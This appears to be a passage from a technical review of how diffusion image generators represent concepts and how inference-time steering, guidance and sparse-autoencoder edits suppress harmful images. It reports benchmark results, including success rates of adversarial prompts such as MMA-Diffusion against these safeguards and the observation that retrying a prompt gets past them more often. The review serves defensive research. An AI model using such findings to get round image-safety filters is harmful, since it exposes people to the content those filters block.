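The directions come from StyleGAN2, where each style number often controls a single feature. For each real photograph, the team makes a StyleGAN copy and an edited version of that copy. They add the same noise to all three pictures and record the h-space activations of each. The rotation from the copy's activations to those of its edited version represents only the edit, not the errors StyleGAN makes when it copies a photograph. The team moves this rotation to the real photograph's position on the sphere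 and trains a network to predict it. One network handles all the edits, whereas Asyrp trains a separate one for each.

On photographs of faces, this method had an FID of 26.8, compared with 53.9 for Asyrp. On cars, the figures were 18.9 and 28.5. A measure of how much edits change other parts of the picture fell from 0.18 to 0.08 for faces and from 0.19 to 0.06 for cars.

This comparison does not isolate the effect of the curve, because the method also gets its directions from StyleGAN2 and computes every shift from an unedited copy of the denoising process. When Sun and colleagues added these changes one at a time, the new network made the intended edit more consistent, rotation better preserved the person's identity, and the unedited copy kept strong edits stable. This is some evidence for rotation, though it is smaller and less detailed than the combined result.

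Even so, the benefit may come from keeping the length constant rather than from following a curve. Rescaling (10, 5) to a length of 10 gives (8.9, 4.5), close to the rotated vector. Whenever the added vector is at right angles to h, a straight step followed by rescaling ends on the same circle as the rotation, slightly less far along it. The sphere also reveals little about how the model organises meaning, because any set of vectors lies on a sphere once each is scaled to length one. Sun and colleagues claim only that a sphere is a useful local description of h-space at each step, not that the whole space is spherical.

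### Diffusion transformers have no narrowest layer

Newer image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX and Qwen-Image replace the U-Net with a diffusion transformer. This network divides the compressed image into small patches, represents each one as a vector and passes all the vectors through a series of blocks. The number of patches stays the same throughout, so there is no h-space. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that SCALEX currently depends on the U-Net's narrowest layer.

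The prompt also enters a diffusion transformer differently than it enters a U-Net, where cross-attention carries information from the text to the image but not back. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook, describes the usual transformer block as two streams, one for text and one for image patches, each with its own weights. The block joins the two sets of vectors for a single attention operation, in which every vector can draw on all the others, and then separates them. The text vectors therefore change from block to block, as *Rare Text Semantics Were Always There in Your Diffusion Transformer* (2025) points out. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers that they also come to contain information about the partly generated image.

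FLUX adds later blocks that process text and image together in one stream, while SANA uses a single stream throughout. Researchers therefore have to choose a stream as well as a block and a denoising step.

Turri, Bucciarelli and colleagues (2026) found in *Few Channels Draw The Whole Picture* that a few channels have much larger average activations than the rest. In five models, zeroing these channels in every block and at every step sharply reduced image quality. Zeroing them in the text stream mainly weakened the match with the prompt, while zeroing them in the image stream also made the pictures look unnatural. Zeroing the same number of channels with the smallest averages had little effect, but this is a weak control because their activations may already have been close to zero.

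Turri and colleagues generated two images from the same starting noise with different prompts, then copied the channels with large activations from one into the other. The second image moved towards the first prompt but kept much of its own content. In FLUX.2-klein, 12 of these channels were enough to roughly separate the main subject from the background. Earlier research found that disturbing such channels damaged fine detail but left the overall content largely unchanged, so their role is still disputed.

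These models also have directions that people can interpret. *RankT2I* (2026) finds a varied set of them in FLUX-based models without training. *MMDiff* (2026) uses a technique that locates a concept by adding an extra vector for a word such as "object". The vector takes in information from the image patches but passes none back, so the picture doesn't change. Comparing the vector with each patch produces a map of where the concept appears.

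Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, traced the path of a prompt through Qwen-Image. The language model that reads the prompt for Qwen-Image adds standard chat markers, such as one that ends the user's turn. On short prompts, the five markers after the prompt received 76 percent of the attention from image patches to text. Yet these markers contained almost no information about the prompt when they entered the transformer. Replacing them with an average from 100 other prompts usually left the picture nearly unchanged.

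The markers get their content inside the network. Li and colleagues found that the first block moves the prompt's meaning into the image patches, and the second moves it from the patches into the markers. Later blocks get the object's identity mainly from the markers. The early blocks determine what the object is, the middle blocks preserve that identity, and the late blocks refine the image.

In line with this, removing the quarter of attention heads that attend most to the prompt's own words lowered a prompt-following score by only 1.4 points. However, the team removed them only in the late denoising steps, after the model had drawn most of the object. Models such as FLUX.1, which use older text encoders, have no chat markers, so this route cannot exist in them in the same form.

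If Li and colleagues are right about Qwen-Image, a safeguard that removes a harmful concept from the prompt's word vectors has to act before the first block. After that, the concept is also in the image patches and soon in the markers, so editing the word vectors alone would not remove it from either.

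## Can steering a model while it generates prevent harmful images?

A company that runs an image generator on its own servers can steer it at every denoising step without changing the model's weights. Guidance changes the predicted noise or the prompt's vectors, while activation steering adds a vector to the network's activations. In published tests, both methods often cut the number of harmful images by half or more, but some usually remain unless the steering is strong enough to ruin the pictures.

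### Pushing each step toward or away from a text

Classifier-free guidance is the standard way to make a diffusion model follow its prompt, and much safety guidance builds on it. At each step, the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt y and once with an empty prompt ∅. The sampler then exaggerates the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z_t, ∅) + ω(ε(z_t, y) − ε(z_t, ∅))

Here z_t is the noisy grid at step t and ω is the guidance scale, which researchers often set to 7.5. If the network predicts 0.20 at some position without the prompt and 0.30 with it, the sampler uses 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.10 = 0.95. Users can also replace ∅ with a negative prompt, which moves the image away from what that prompt describes.

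Safe Latent Diffusion, which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in the same paper as I2P, adds a third prediction for a text u that lists unwanted content. Kil and colleagues write its rule as

ε̂_safe = ε̂ − γ ⊙ (ε(z_t, u) − ε(z_t, ∅))

where ⊙ means multiplying position by position. The grid of strengths γ takes effect only where the image is heading towards the unwanted content. In the example, if the prediction for u is 0.26 and γ is 5, the sampler subtracts 5 × 0.06 = 0.30 and uses 0.65.

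Xiang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Collides*, found that Safe Latent Diffusion's strongest setting cut the share of harmful images on I2P from 42.2 to 12.7 percent. The method is much less effective against prompts written to defeat safeguards. *Decoupled Safety Control* (2026) reports that 96.2 percent of the nudity attacks in a set called MMA-Diffusion succeeded against the unprotected model, and 88.1 percent succeeded against Safe Latent Diffusion. It also raised FID on ordinary captions from 25.0 to 36.5.

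### Suppressing several kinds of harm at once

Safe Latent Diffusion normally puts all seven categories of harm into one text. Xiang and colleagues tested whether a longer list gives more protection by running the method on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with different texts. They counted an image as harmful if either Q16 or NudeNet flagged it.

| Guidance steers away from | Harmful images, sexual prompts | Harmful images, violent prompts |
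|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 52.8% |
| Hate | 72.4% | 34.6% |
| Sexual content | 3.2% | 26.4% |
| Violence | 59.4% | 6.2% |
| Illegal activity | 64.6% | 18.6% |
| Hate and sexual content | 5.8% | 20.4% |
| All categories | 48.8% | 13.6% |

On sexual prompts, steering away from sexual content alone removed nearly all the harmful images, while steering away from everything left the rate of harmful images at almost 49 percent. Steering away from hate raised that rate above what it was with no guidance.

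For example, suppose the direction for sexual content is (1, 0) and the direction for hate is (−0.6, 0.8). Subtracting the hate direction moves the image by (0.6, −0.8), which is partly towards sexual content. The average of the two directions is (0.2, 0.4), so subtracting it moves the image away from sexual content by 0.2 instead of 1. The network doesn't simply average the directions when it is given a combined text, but Xiang and colleagues measured how much of each category's direction remained in the combined one and found that the sexual direction was considerably weaker on sexual prompts. The angles between the directions also changed from step to step.

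To fix this, they make a separate prediction for each category at every step, find the category whose direction is closest to the prompt's, and subtract only that direction. On I2P this lowered the share of harmful images from 12.7 to 10.2 percent, so conflicts between categories account for only a small part of what Safe Latent Diffusion misses there. The drop was larger on T2VSafetyBench, a set of prompts for testing video generators, from 25.2 to 9.8 percent. FID hardly changed.

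Results were worse when Xiang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each prompt and pick one category before generation started. This gave 12.3 percent on T2VSafetyBench, but on another set, Unsafe Diffusion, it gave 20.1 percent, worse than the 15.7 percent for the full list. They suggest that GPT-4o misjudged ambiguous prompts and that a category fixed at the start cannot be changed as the image develops.

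### Deciding where to push, and how hard

Kil and colleagues argue that even a single category is too broad for one text to cover, because "sexual content" includes naked bodies, sexual acts and suggestive poses. They divide each category into families like these and give each family harmful keywords, example images and a safe counterpart, such as "clothed person" for "naked body".

Their guidance switches on when the prompt's direction comes close enough to the harmful one, and it then stays on for the remaining steps. The network's cross-attention shows which parts of the grid match each family, and the software assigns each position to the family that matches it best. At those positions it adds

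s × (direction towards the safe counterpart − direction towards the harmful family)

where s is a fixed strength. Safe Latent Diffusion only pushes away from harm, across the whole image, whereas this method also gives each region something to become. The example images help with prompts that avoid harmful words. "A dark exchange in an alley" names no drugs, but parts of the resulting picture may still resemble the examples of a drug deal.

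*Decoupled Safety Control* addresses the strength of the push. It supplements an existing safeguard. At each step, it measures how closely each possible correction matches the unsafe content in the current image and how much it overlaps with what the rest of the prompt asks for. It discards corrections that overlap too much and applies the remaining one that best matches the unsafe content. If none remain, the original safeguard runs unchanged.

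With this addition, the success rate of MMA-Diffusion attacks on Safe Latent Diffusion fell from 88.1 to 16.9 percent. Adding it to SAFREE, a safeguard that removes the harmful component from the prompt's word vectors, lowered the rate from 60.1 to 16.7 percent. FID improved in both cases, to 32.7 and 21.0, while CLIP scores, which are cosines multiplied by 100, dropped by about 0.6 points. Better timing and strength alone produced this large improvement, although about one attack in six still worked.

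### Letting a detector correct the prompt

The methods above describe harm in words. Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use a detector instead. At a given step, the software estimates the finished image x̂₀ from the current noisy one and passes it to a safety function g, which returns a higher number for a safer image. It then works backwards through the diffusion model to find out how a small change in the text embedding e would alter that number, and moves the embedding in the direction that raises it:

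e ← e + ρ ∇_e g(x̂₀)

The constant ρ sets the size of the move. For nudity, g is minus the sum of NudeNet's confidence scores for exposed body parts. For violence, g is minus the CLIP score between the image and a text about violence.

Na and colleagues also tested using the detector to change the noisy image directly. A detector's score only roughly approximates the probability that an image is safe, so pushing the image towards a high score can take it away from anything the model would normally generate. When only the text embedding changes, the image still comes from the model's own response to a text vector. In a two-dimensional example with a known correct answer, both methods worked when the safety function had the right shape. When the function ranked points correctly but had the wrong shape, changing the image directly distorted the results more.

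When unprotected Stable Diffusion 1.4 was given attack prompts for nudity, only 8 percent of its images were free of detected nudity. Safe Latent Diffusion raised this to 76 percent and the new method to 79 percent, but the new method changed the images much less. Similarity to the original images, measured as 1 minus LPIPS, was 0.90 for the new method and 0.65 for Safe Latent Diffusion. A stronger setting of the new method reached 92 percent with a similarity of 0.84.

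That comparison favours the new method because it uses NudeNet both to steer generation and to score the images, so Na and colleagues also scored the images with another nudity classifier. Their violence test is a cleaner check because it uses CLIP for steering and GPT-4o for scoring. At the strongest setting reported, the share of images that GPT-4o classified as safe rose from 11 to 70 percent on FLUX and from 12 to 68 percent on Stable Diffusion 3. Nearly a third of the images from the attack prompts were still violent. The similarity scores at those settings were 0.60 and 0.57, so the images had also changed a good deal.

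Working backwards through the network takes a lot of memory. A batch of four images needed 45.4 gigabytes, compared with 8.2 for the plain model and 13.5 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Generation took between 24 and 51 seconds, depending on how often the software updated the embedding, compared with 16 seconds for the plain model and 23 for Safe Latent Diffusion. Storing numbers at half precision halved memory use without reducing safety much.

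### Learning a vector for safety

Activation steering acts further inside the network. In *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) add a vector to h-space, the activations at the narrowest layer of the U-Net. Their method needs only the diffusion model, not a classifier or labelled images.

To find a vector for "female", they generate 1,000 images from a prompt such as "a photo of a woman". They add noise to these images and ask the same model to remove it, but now with the prompt "a photo of a person", which omits the concept. The weights stay frozen. The only thing that training can change is a vector c, which the software adds to h-space at every step:

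c* = the c that minimises the average of ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, y⁻, c)‖²

Here x_t is a noisy image of a woman, y⁻ is the prompt without the concept, and ε is the noise that the network has to predict. Because y⁻ doesn't mention that the person is a woman, the network can predict the noise better if c supplies that information. After 10,000 training steps, adding c to a new generation makes the person female. A vector for "running" learned from pictures of dogs also worked on cats and people.

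To make generation safer, Li and colleagues trained an "anti-sexual" vector, which represents the absence of sexual content. Listing every opposite of "sexual" would be difficult, so they used a negative prompt. They generated images from "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as the negative prompt, then trained the vector so that the model would reproduce those images from "a gorgeous person" without the negative prompt. This worked better than learning a vector for sexual content and subtracting it.

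They tested the vectors on I2P with Stable Diffusion 1.4, generating five images per prompt. The table shows the share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged.

| I2P category | No safeguard | Vectors only | Safe Latent Diffusion only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 38% | 22% | 15% | 9% |
| Violence | 44% | 30% | 21% | 16% |
| Shocking | 51% | 36% | 32% | 25% |
| Hate | 41% | 29% | 18% | 20% |
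| All seven | 41% | 27% | 20% | 16% |

The vectors removed about a third of the inappropriate images, fewer than the older guidance method, Safe Latent Diffusion, but they did less damage to ordinary pictures. FID rose from 14.09 to 15.98 with the vectors and to 19.35 with Safe Latent Diffusion. Using both methods gave the lowest overall rate of inappropriate images, so they remove partly different images. Hate is the exception, though the increase from 18 to 20 percent is within the margin of error. Adding the vectors to a model already treated with ESD, which retrains the weights to erase a concept, lowered its overall rate from 32 to 27 percent.

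Li and colleagues found it hard to learn one vector for "safety" as a whole, so they learned a separate vector for each category and added them together. Vectors for abstract categories such as hate, which can look like almost anything, made images safer but lowered their quality more than the other vectors did. The final version therefore used only the anti-sexual and anti-violence vectors. Those two vectors also reduced harassment from 34 to 18 percent, so their effect extends beyond sexual and violent content.

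The vectors can also help when a model handles negation poorly. Stable Diffusion, for example, often draws violence when a prompt says "no violence". Li and colleagues wrote 200 prompts that asked for fair or safe content and added the matching vector to each. The share of violent images fell from 46 to 32 percent and the share of sexual ones from 43 to 26 percent. Both rates are still high, given that the prompts asked for safe content.

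### Balancing gender across many images

The same technique can also make a set of images less biased. For each image, the software adds either the "male" or the "female" vector, with equal probability. Li and colleagues measured the remaining imbalance with a deviation ratio. With C groups, where group c appears in N_c of N images, the ratio is

Δ = the largest value of |N_c/N − 1/C| / (1 − 1/C)

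The ratio is 0 for a perfect balance and 1 if every image shows the same group. Averaged over 36 professions, the ratio for gender fell from 0.68 to 0.17. With two genders, that is a change from an 84 to 16 split to roughly 59 to 41. A model that produced each gender with equal probability would still average about 0.07 with 150 images per profession.

The vectors came from pictures of a "person", with no profession in the prompt. UCE, which edits the model's weights, needs a separate correction for each profession. It did nearly as well as the vectors on plain prompts, with a ratio of 0.22. Adding the word "successful", which makes Stable Diffusion draw more men, raised UCE's ratio to 0.52, while the vectors' ratio was 0.23. For race, the two methods were about equal on plain prompts (0.21 for UCE and 0.23 for the vectors), and the vectors did better on the harder prompts.

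Some professions remained unbalanced. The ratio for secretaries fell only from 0.64 to 0.36, so the vector did not always override what the model associates with the word. CLIP classified the gender and race of the people in the images, so its mistakes affect all these figures. A developer would also need a rule for when to apply the vectors, since the male vector should not be used when a prompt asks for a woman.

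### Steering a diffusion transformer

Diffusion transformers have no h-space, so *SHIFT* steers the text stream of FLUX instead. It changes the text vectors output by each of the 19 blocks that keep text and image in separate streams.

The exact position of the edit matters because each block adds an update to the text vectors it receives. For a harmless prompt, the block receives X⁻, computes the update R⁻, and outputs X⁻ + R⁻. For a harmful prompt, it outputs X⁺ + R⁺. If an edit changes only the update, from R⁺ to R⁻, the output is X⁺ + R⁻, which still contains the harmful input. Editing the output can turn X⁺ + R⁺ into exactly X⁻ + R⁻.

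To build a vector for nudity, the team combined 15 descriptions of people with nine settings, which gave 135 harmless prompts such as "a girl on a beach". Each has a partner with the word "nudity" added at the end. The software runs both prompts, subtracts one set of activations from the other and averages the differences over all the pairs. It does this separately for each position in the text and scales each result to length one. During generation, it subtracts the vector v from the text vector X at each position:

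X′ = X − αv

It then rescales X′ to the original length of X. Building the vector and the accompanying classifiers takes about 16 minutes and does not require training the diffusion model.

A relevance gate sets the strength α for each prompt. Let c be the cosine between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and for the word "nudity", with negative values set to 0 and values above 0.15 set to 0.15. At each block, a linear classifier also estimates the probability p that the concept is present in the current activations. The strength is

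α = γ × c × p/(1 − p)

where γ is a constant and the last factor cannot exceed 20. With γ = 225, a prompt with c = 0.038, the median for nudity on I2P, has a strength of about 8.6 when p is one half. If c is zero, the text stream stays unchanged. Depending on the category of harm, this was the case for between 44 and 77 percent of ordinary captions. The upper limit on c prevents a different failure. Without it, steering away from nudity could remove the whole person from the picture.

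On I2P, the method reduced NudeNet's detections in images from FLUX.1[schnell], a version that generates in four steps, from 612 to 105. The best of the competing methods, which all alter the weights, reduced them to 342. These counts include feet, armpits and bellies, but detections of female breasts and genitalia alone also fell, from 190 to 22. FID on ordinary captions rose only from 31.63 to 31.91.

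The team also varied the strength without the gate, so that every prompt received the same push.

| Strength | Nudity detections | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 612 | 31.63 | 31.59 |
| 25 | 112 | 32.16 | 31.42 |
| 30 | 85 | 32.3 | 31.18 |
| 35 | 52 | 32.5 | 30.84 |

Stronger steering caught more nudity but made images follow ordinary captions slightly less well. Averages like these can hide large changes in individual pictures. In tests of removing glasses, hats and smiles, raising the strength from 10 to 30 cut the share of images that still had the feature from 80 to 49 percent. It also doubled the change to the rest of the picture, measured by LPIPS, from 0.27 to 0.54.

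One vector from the first denoising step works as well as a separate vector for each step. A safeguard in the text stream has to act early. In an experiment on removing the cartoon dog Snoopy, steering only the first two of the four steps was almost as effective as steering all four, while steering only the last two did very little. *SHIFT* cites earlier research on the same model, which found that the text stream's share of the influence on the image fell from 90 percent at the first step to 5 percent at the last.

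### Removing seven kinds of harm from FLUX

The results were weaker when the team removed all seven I2P categories at once from FLUX.1[dev], the slower and more detailed version of the model. The share of images that Q16 or NudeNet flagged fell from 38.4 to 15.4 percent overall, but only from 49.62 to 23.70 percent on sexual prompts. The wide list of body parts inflates both figures for sexual prompts. The CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 30.91 to 28.58, a much larger drop than when the team removed only nudity.

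Each category has its own gate, and the software adds the vectors for all open gates. Adding them could have caused the conflicts that Xiang and colleagues found, but there was no sign of them. On the faster model, prompts in two or more categories had a lower flagged rate after steering (4.2 percent) than prompts in a single category (5.8 percent).

The likely reason is that the vectors for different harms are nearly parallel in FLUX's text stream, with cosines between 0.81 and 0.96, so they don't cancel when added but produce a longer vector in roughly the same direction. Xiang and colleagues measured directions in the predicted noise of an older model, so the two findings are compatible. Part of the similarity may come from how the team built the vectors. Every category used the same 135 prompts with a word or two added at the end, so all the vectors may share a component that represents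 an added word.

The steering works even when the prompt doesn't name the concept. Only 72 of I2P's 4,703 prompts explicitly refer to nudity, and detections of nudity fell by 73 percent on the rest. Steering away from "Snoopy" also worked on "Charlie Brown's dog". But the team did not test the method against attackers who adjust their prompts to evade it, and recommends it only for models that a company hosts itself.

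### When should steering act?

Subtracting a fixed vector assumes that harmful and harmless activations differ by a constant shift. Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) point out cases where this assumption fails. For example, if the two groups have the same average but differently shaped distributions, subtracting the difference between their averages changes nothing.

Their method, conditioned activation transport, trains a small network T to move harmful activations to where harmless ones lie. The training data are 2,300 pairs of similar prompts in 23 subcategories, such as a hydroponic kit for growing lettuce and one for growing marijuana. For each pair, with harmless activations z_s and harmful ones z_u, training minimises

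‖z_s − T(z_u)‖ + λ‖z_s − T(z_s)‖

The first term moves harmful activations to their harmless partners. The second, weighted by λ, penalises T for changing activations that are already harmless.

A separate gate controls whether T is applied. An earlier design puts a box around the harmful activations and applies T when an activation falls inside it. Chrabąszcz and colleagues propose an ellipsoid instead, which fits the harmful activations more closely and should include fewer harmless ones.

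They tested the method on Z-Image, a diffusion transformer, and on Infinity, which generates an image piece by piece instead of removing noise. ShieldGemma, a vision-language model, judged the images generated from 230 held-out harmful prompts. The CLIP scores are for ordinary captions and are given as unscaled cosine similarities.

| Method | Z-Image: harmful | Z-Image: CLIP | Infinity: harmful | Infinity: CLIP |
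|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 33.9% | 0.35 | 31.7% | 0.33 |
| Fixed vector | 9.6% | 0.34 | 12.2% | 0.32 |
| Rescaling and shifting each channel | 2.6% | 0.22 | 2.6% | 0.16 |
| Conditioned activation transport | 7.0% | 0.33 | 4.8% | 0.32 |

The third method has the lowest rates because it ruins the images. Without a gate, its rate on Infinity was zero, but its CLIP score was 0.07, which means the images were essentially noise.

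The trained network's advantage over a fixed vector is smaller than the argument about shapes would suggest. With the network, Z-Image produced harmful images for 16 of 230 prompts (7.0 percent), compared with 22 (9.6 percent) with the fixed vector. Infinity produced 11 with the network and 28 with the fixed vector, which is better evidence that the network helps.

Neither of the best results used the new ellipsoid gate. The Z-Image result used no gate, and the Infinity result used the older box. With the ellipsoid gate, every steering method tested on Z-Image left 34.8 percent of the images harmful, about the same as no steering, so the gate probably almost never opened. The second term of the training objective seems to be the main reason steering leaves harmless images unchanged.

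The best place to steer also differed between the models. On Infinity, steering only the text part left 30.4 percent of images harmful and steering only the image part left 33.0 percent, while steering both left 4.8 percent. On Z-Image, steering only the text part left 2.2 percent harmful, compared with 7.0 percent for both. Chrabąszcz and colleagues average the activations over all positions before passing them to the gate and the network, and warn that this could miss something harmful in a small part of the image.

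### Does steering work on a new kind of harm?

A developer cannot collect examples of every harm in advance. In *Robust and Generalizable Safety Steering for Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a steering method on six of the seven I2P categories, then adapted it to the seventh, sexual content, with a few examples. This tests how easily a developer can extend a safeguard to a new harm, but it doesn't show that the safeguard would work on a harm for which the developer has no examples.

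The method uses a sparse autoencoder. Its encoder turns activations into a few active features, and its decoder turns those features back into activations. Xue and colleagues train it on the differences between safe and harmful versions of the same prompt. For the new category, they keep the encoder and retrain only the decoder. During generation, the method either blends the current activations with the decoder's output or pushes them away from features associated with harm.

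On FLUX.1[dev], the share of flagged images fell from 16.5 to 8.0 percent for sexual prompts and from 24.7 to 11.5 percent across all seven categories. *SHIFT* started from 49.6 percent for the same model and I2P category. Much of the difference between the starting percentages probably comes from which body parts each team counted, so the percentages cannot be compared directly. Both methods reduced the number of flagged images for sexual prompts by about 52 percent.

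How well steering carried over depended on which part of the model it acted on. Xue and colleagues compared the text encoder, the blocks with separate text and image streams, and the later blocks that process both together. After adaptation to sexual content, steering in the two-stream blocks gave the lowest rate across all categories, at 18.9 percent, and also worked best against the MMA-Diffusion attacks. Steering in the later blocks gave 24.4 percent, almost the same as no steering, and adapting to the new category had weakened protection against the old ones. Xue and colleagues think that activations in the later blocks are too closely tied to the details of the picture.

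Methods from the U-Net era did not work well on FLUX. SAFREE, which edits the prompt's word vectors, raised the overall share of flagged images from 24.7 to 30.1 percent, although it lowered the share on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. Xue and colleagues had to make their own adaptation of SAFREE for these models, so a better one might improve the results.

They also generated ten images for each prompt and counted how many prompts gave at least one flagged image. For sexual prompts, steering reduced that share from 45 to 30 percent on FLUX and from 68 to 45 percent on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. A user who can try the same prompt ten times will therefore get past the safeguard far more often than the rate for single images suggests.

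## Is it better to read latent features than to edit them?

Xue and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to change a generator's activations. The same kind of network can instead detect whether the activations contain a harmful concept, without changing them. In tests on image generators, detection has worked more reliably than editing, though detectors miss some harmful images and block some harmless ones.

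### Splitting activations into features

A single unit often responds to several unrelated things. To separate them, a sparse autoencoder converts a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, only a few of which are nonzero at once. Ideally, each feature corresponds to one thing that a person can name.

Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, trained two sparse autoencoders on Stable Diffusion 1.5, one for objects and one for artistic styles. Each takes its input from one cross-attention block, whose output is a grid of 16 by 16 patches with 1,280 numbers per patch. The encoder turns the vector x for one patch into 20,480 features:

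z = TopK(W_enc(x − b))

Here W_enc is a trained matrix, b is a trained vector, and TopK keeps the 32 largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = W_dec z + b

Each column of W_dec is a latent direction, so the rebuilt activation is b plus a weighted sum of 32 directions. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + αL_aux

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activation. The second, with α = 1/32, is the error when only long-inactive features are used to rebuild it, which pushes those features to become useful. The two finished autoencoders left 18 and 20 percent of the variation in the activations unexplained.

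Training uses no labels, so Cywiński and Deja had to work out afterwards which features matched which concept. At each denoising step, they compared patches from images with and without the concept. If μ_i is the average activation of feature i, its score is

score = μ_i(with) / Σ_j μ_j(with) − μ_i(without) / Σ_j μ_j(without)

If a feature accounts for 5 percent of all feature activation in pictures of horses and 0.1 percent in other pictures, its score for horses is the difference, 0.049. A feature that accounts for the same share in both groups scores zero, however active it is. Nearly all features scored close to zero for any given concept. The team selected one feature per style at each step and an average of 1.9 per object.

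A simple classifier that used only these few selected features recognised the object with high accuracy at most denoising steps. The activations came from the part of each step that does not receive the prompt, so the classifier was not just detecting the prompt's words.

### Erasing a concept with a negative multiplier

SAeUron erases a concept by changing the concept's features while the model runs. Whenever a selected feature's activation f is above its usual average, SAeUron replaces f with γmf, where m is the feature's average activation on images with the concept and γ is a negative number. If f is 3, m is 2 and γ is −5, the new value is −30. The negative value pushes the activation the opposite way, while setting the feature to zero would only remove its contribution. The decoder then turns the edited features back into an activation, and SAeUron adds back the part of the original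 activation that the autoencoder could not rebuild.

Cywiński and Deja tested this on UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark with 20 kinds of object and 50 styles. Each prompt asks for an object in a style, and classifiers try to recognise both in the result. If the concept to remove is dogs, the benchmark measures three accuracies:

- Unlearning accuracy is the share of images from prompts about dogs that the classifier does not recognise as dogs.
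- In-domain retain accuracy is the share of images of other objects that it still recognises correctly.
- Cross-domain retain accuracy is the share of images whose style it still recognises.

For styles, SAeUron averaged 97.85 percent over the three measures, compared with 91.17 percent for ESD, the best of the older methods. For objects, it averaged 83.69 percent, compared with 94.28 percent for SalUn, which retrains selected weights. A multiplier of −1 worked for every style, but objects needed separate tuning and multipliers as large as −30.

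The method also depends on the autoencoder's training data. When Cywiński and Deja trained one on only half the styles, unlearning accuracy was 99.76 percent for those styles and 51 percent for the others.

Unlearning accuracy, like a count of detected nudity, scores a ruined image as a success. It can also make an attack look more successful than it is. In one test, an attacker adjusted a short prefix to the prompt over 40 rounds, and SAeUron's unlearning accuracy on objects fell from about 84 to 34 percent. Cywiński and Deja found that the object was usually still absent from the images and that the classifier's labels were more or less random. If each round's label were drawn independently at random from 20 objects, the right one would come up at least once in 87 percent of attacks.

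### What the multiplier does to the activations

*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) examines what such edits do inside the network. It compares SAeUron with three other autoencoders. Two of them, SAEmnesia and G-SAE, are trained with labels that tie each concept to a particular feature. The third runs on SDXL Turbo, a faster generator. For each method, the team recorded activations with and without the edit in the patches where the autoencoder detected the concept.

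| Autoencoder | Activation values outside the original range | Vector lengths outside the original range | Images with artifacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 27.6% | 51.3% | 57.0% |
| SAEmnesia | 28.0% | 44.7% | 49.8% |
| G-SAE | 18.8% | 99.5% | 43.1% |
| SDXL Turbo autoencoder | 83.7% | 100% | 61.0% |

The first two columns use a moderate multiplier. The vectors normally had a length of around 100, but some reached 1,000 after editing. Training never exposed the later layers to such activations, so they haven't learned to turn them into a sensible picture.

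A vision-language model counted the artifacts, which included large grey patches, nearly blank images and ghostly silhouettes. It found them in 1 or 2 percent of unedited images. It undercounted them in the edited images. On a sample of 150 images, 18 people found artifacts in 90.7 percent of SAEmnesia's pictures, while the model found them in 39.5 percent.

The size of the shift doesn't predict the artifact rate very well. G-SAE pushed almost every vector outside the normal range of lengths but had the lowest artifact rate of the four. Keeping the same features and changing only the edit gives better evidence that the multiplier causes the damage.

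### Replacing patches instead

Cassano and colleagues use the features only to find the concept. They mark every patch where a selected feature exceeds its average, along with the patches next to it. They then overwrite each marked patch with the activations of an unmarked patch, chosen at random from the same image at the same step:

x̃(h, w) = x(h′, w′) if patch (h, w) is marked, and x(h, w) otherwise

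Here (h, w) is a position in the grid and (h′, w′) is the position of the randomly chosen patch. If a horse covers 40 of the 256 patches, for example, those patches and their neighbours receive copies of grass or sky. The network computed these vectors itself, so each one is normal, although their arrangement may not be. The method has no multiplier, so it doesn't need tuning for each concept.

With patch replacement, the artifact rate fell to 16.3 percent for SAeUron, 15.5 percent for SAEmnesia, 22.5 percent for G-SAE and 8.0 percent for the SDXL Turbo autoencoder. Twenty-six people compared pairs of SAEmnesia images, one made with patch replacement and the other with the multiplier. They preferred patch replacement in 75 percent of judgements and the multiplier in 4 percent, and called both images bad in 20 percent.

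The table shows the results for removing objects on UnlearnCanvas. Cassano and colleagues' figures for SAeUron differ slightly from those Cywiński and Deja first reported.

| Method | Unlearning | In-domain retain | Cross-domain retain | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAeUron | 87.16% | 85.57% | 74.14% | 82.29% |
| SAeUron, patches replaced | 85.37% | 81.14% | 86.55% | 84.35% |
| SAEmnesia | 94.65% | 91.39% | 88.48% | 91.51% |
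| SAEmnesia, patches replaced | 91.37% | 91.92% | 97.97% | 93.45% |
| G-SAE | 78.14% | 96.14% | 95.56% | 89.94% |
| G-SAE, patches replaced | 94.02% | 96.11% | 95.87% | 95.33% |
| SalUn (retrains weights) | 86.91% | 96.35% | 99.59% | 94.28% |

The best average, 95.33 percent, is 3.82 points above that of SAEmnesia, the best earlier method that uses a sparse autoencoder to remove objects, but only about one point above that of SalUn, which uses no autoencoder. For SAeUron and SAEmnesia, patch replacement removed slightly fewer objects than the multiplier did, and the gain came mainly from preserving the style.

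Replacing patches works only where the object is detected. When the ring of neighbouring patches was not replaced as well, SAeUron's unlearning accuracy was 49 percent, because traces of an object spread beyond the patches where its feature is active. In SAeUron's images, the artifact rate for birds fell from 98 to 4 percent, but it barely changed for dogs and did not change for humans. On SDXL Turbo, unlearning accuracy was 14 percent with either kind of edit, so the low artifact rate there comes largely from pictures that still show the object.

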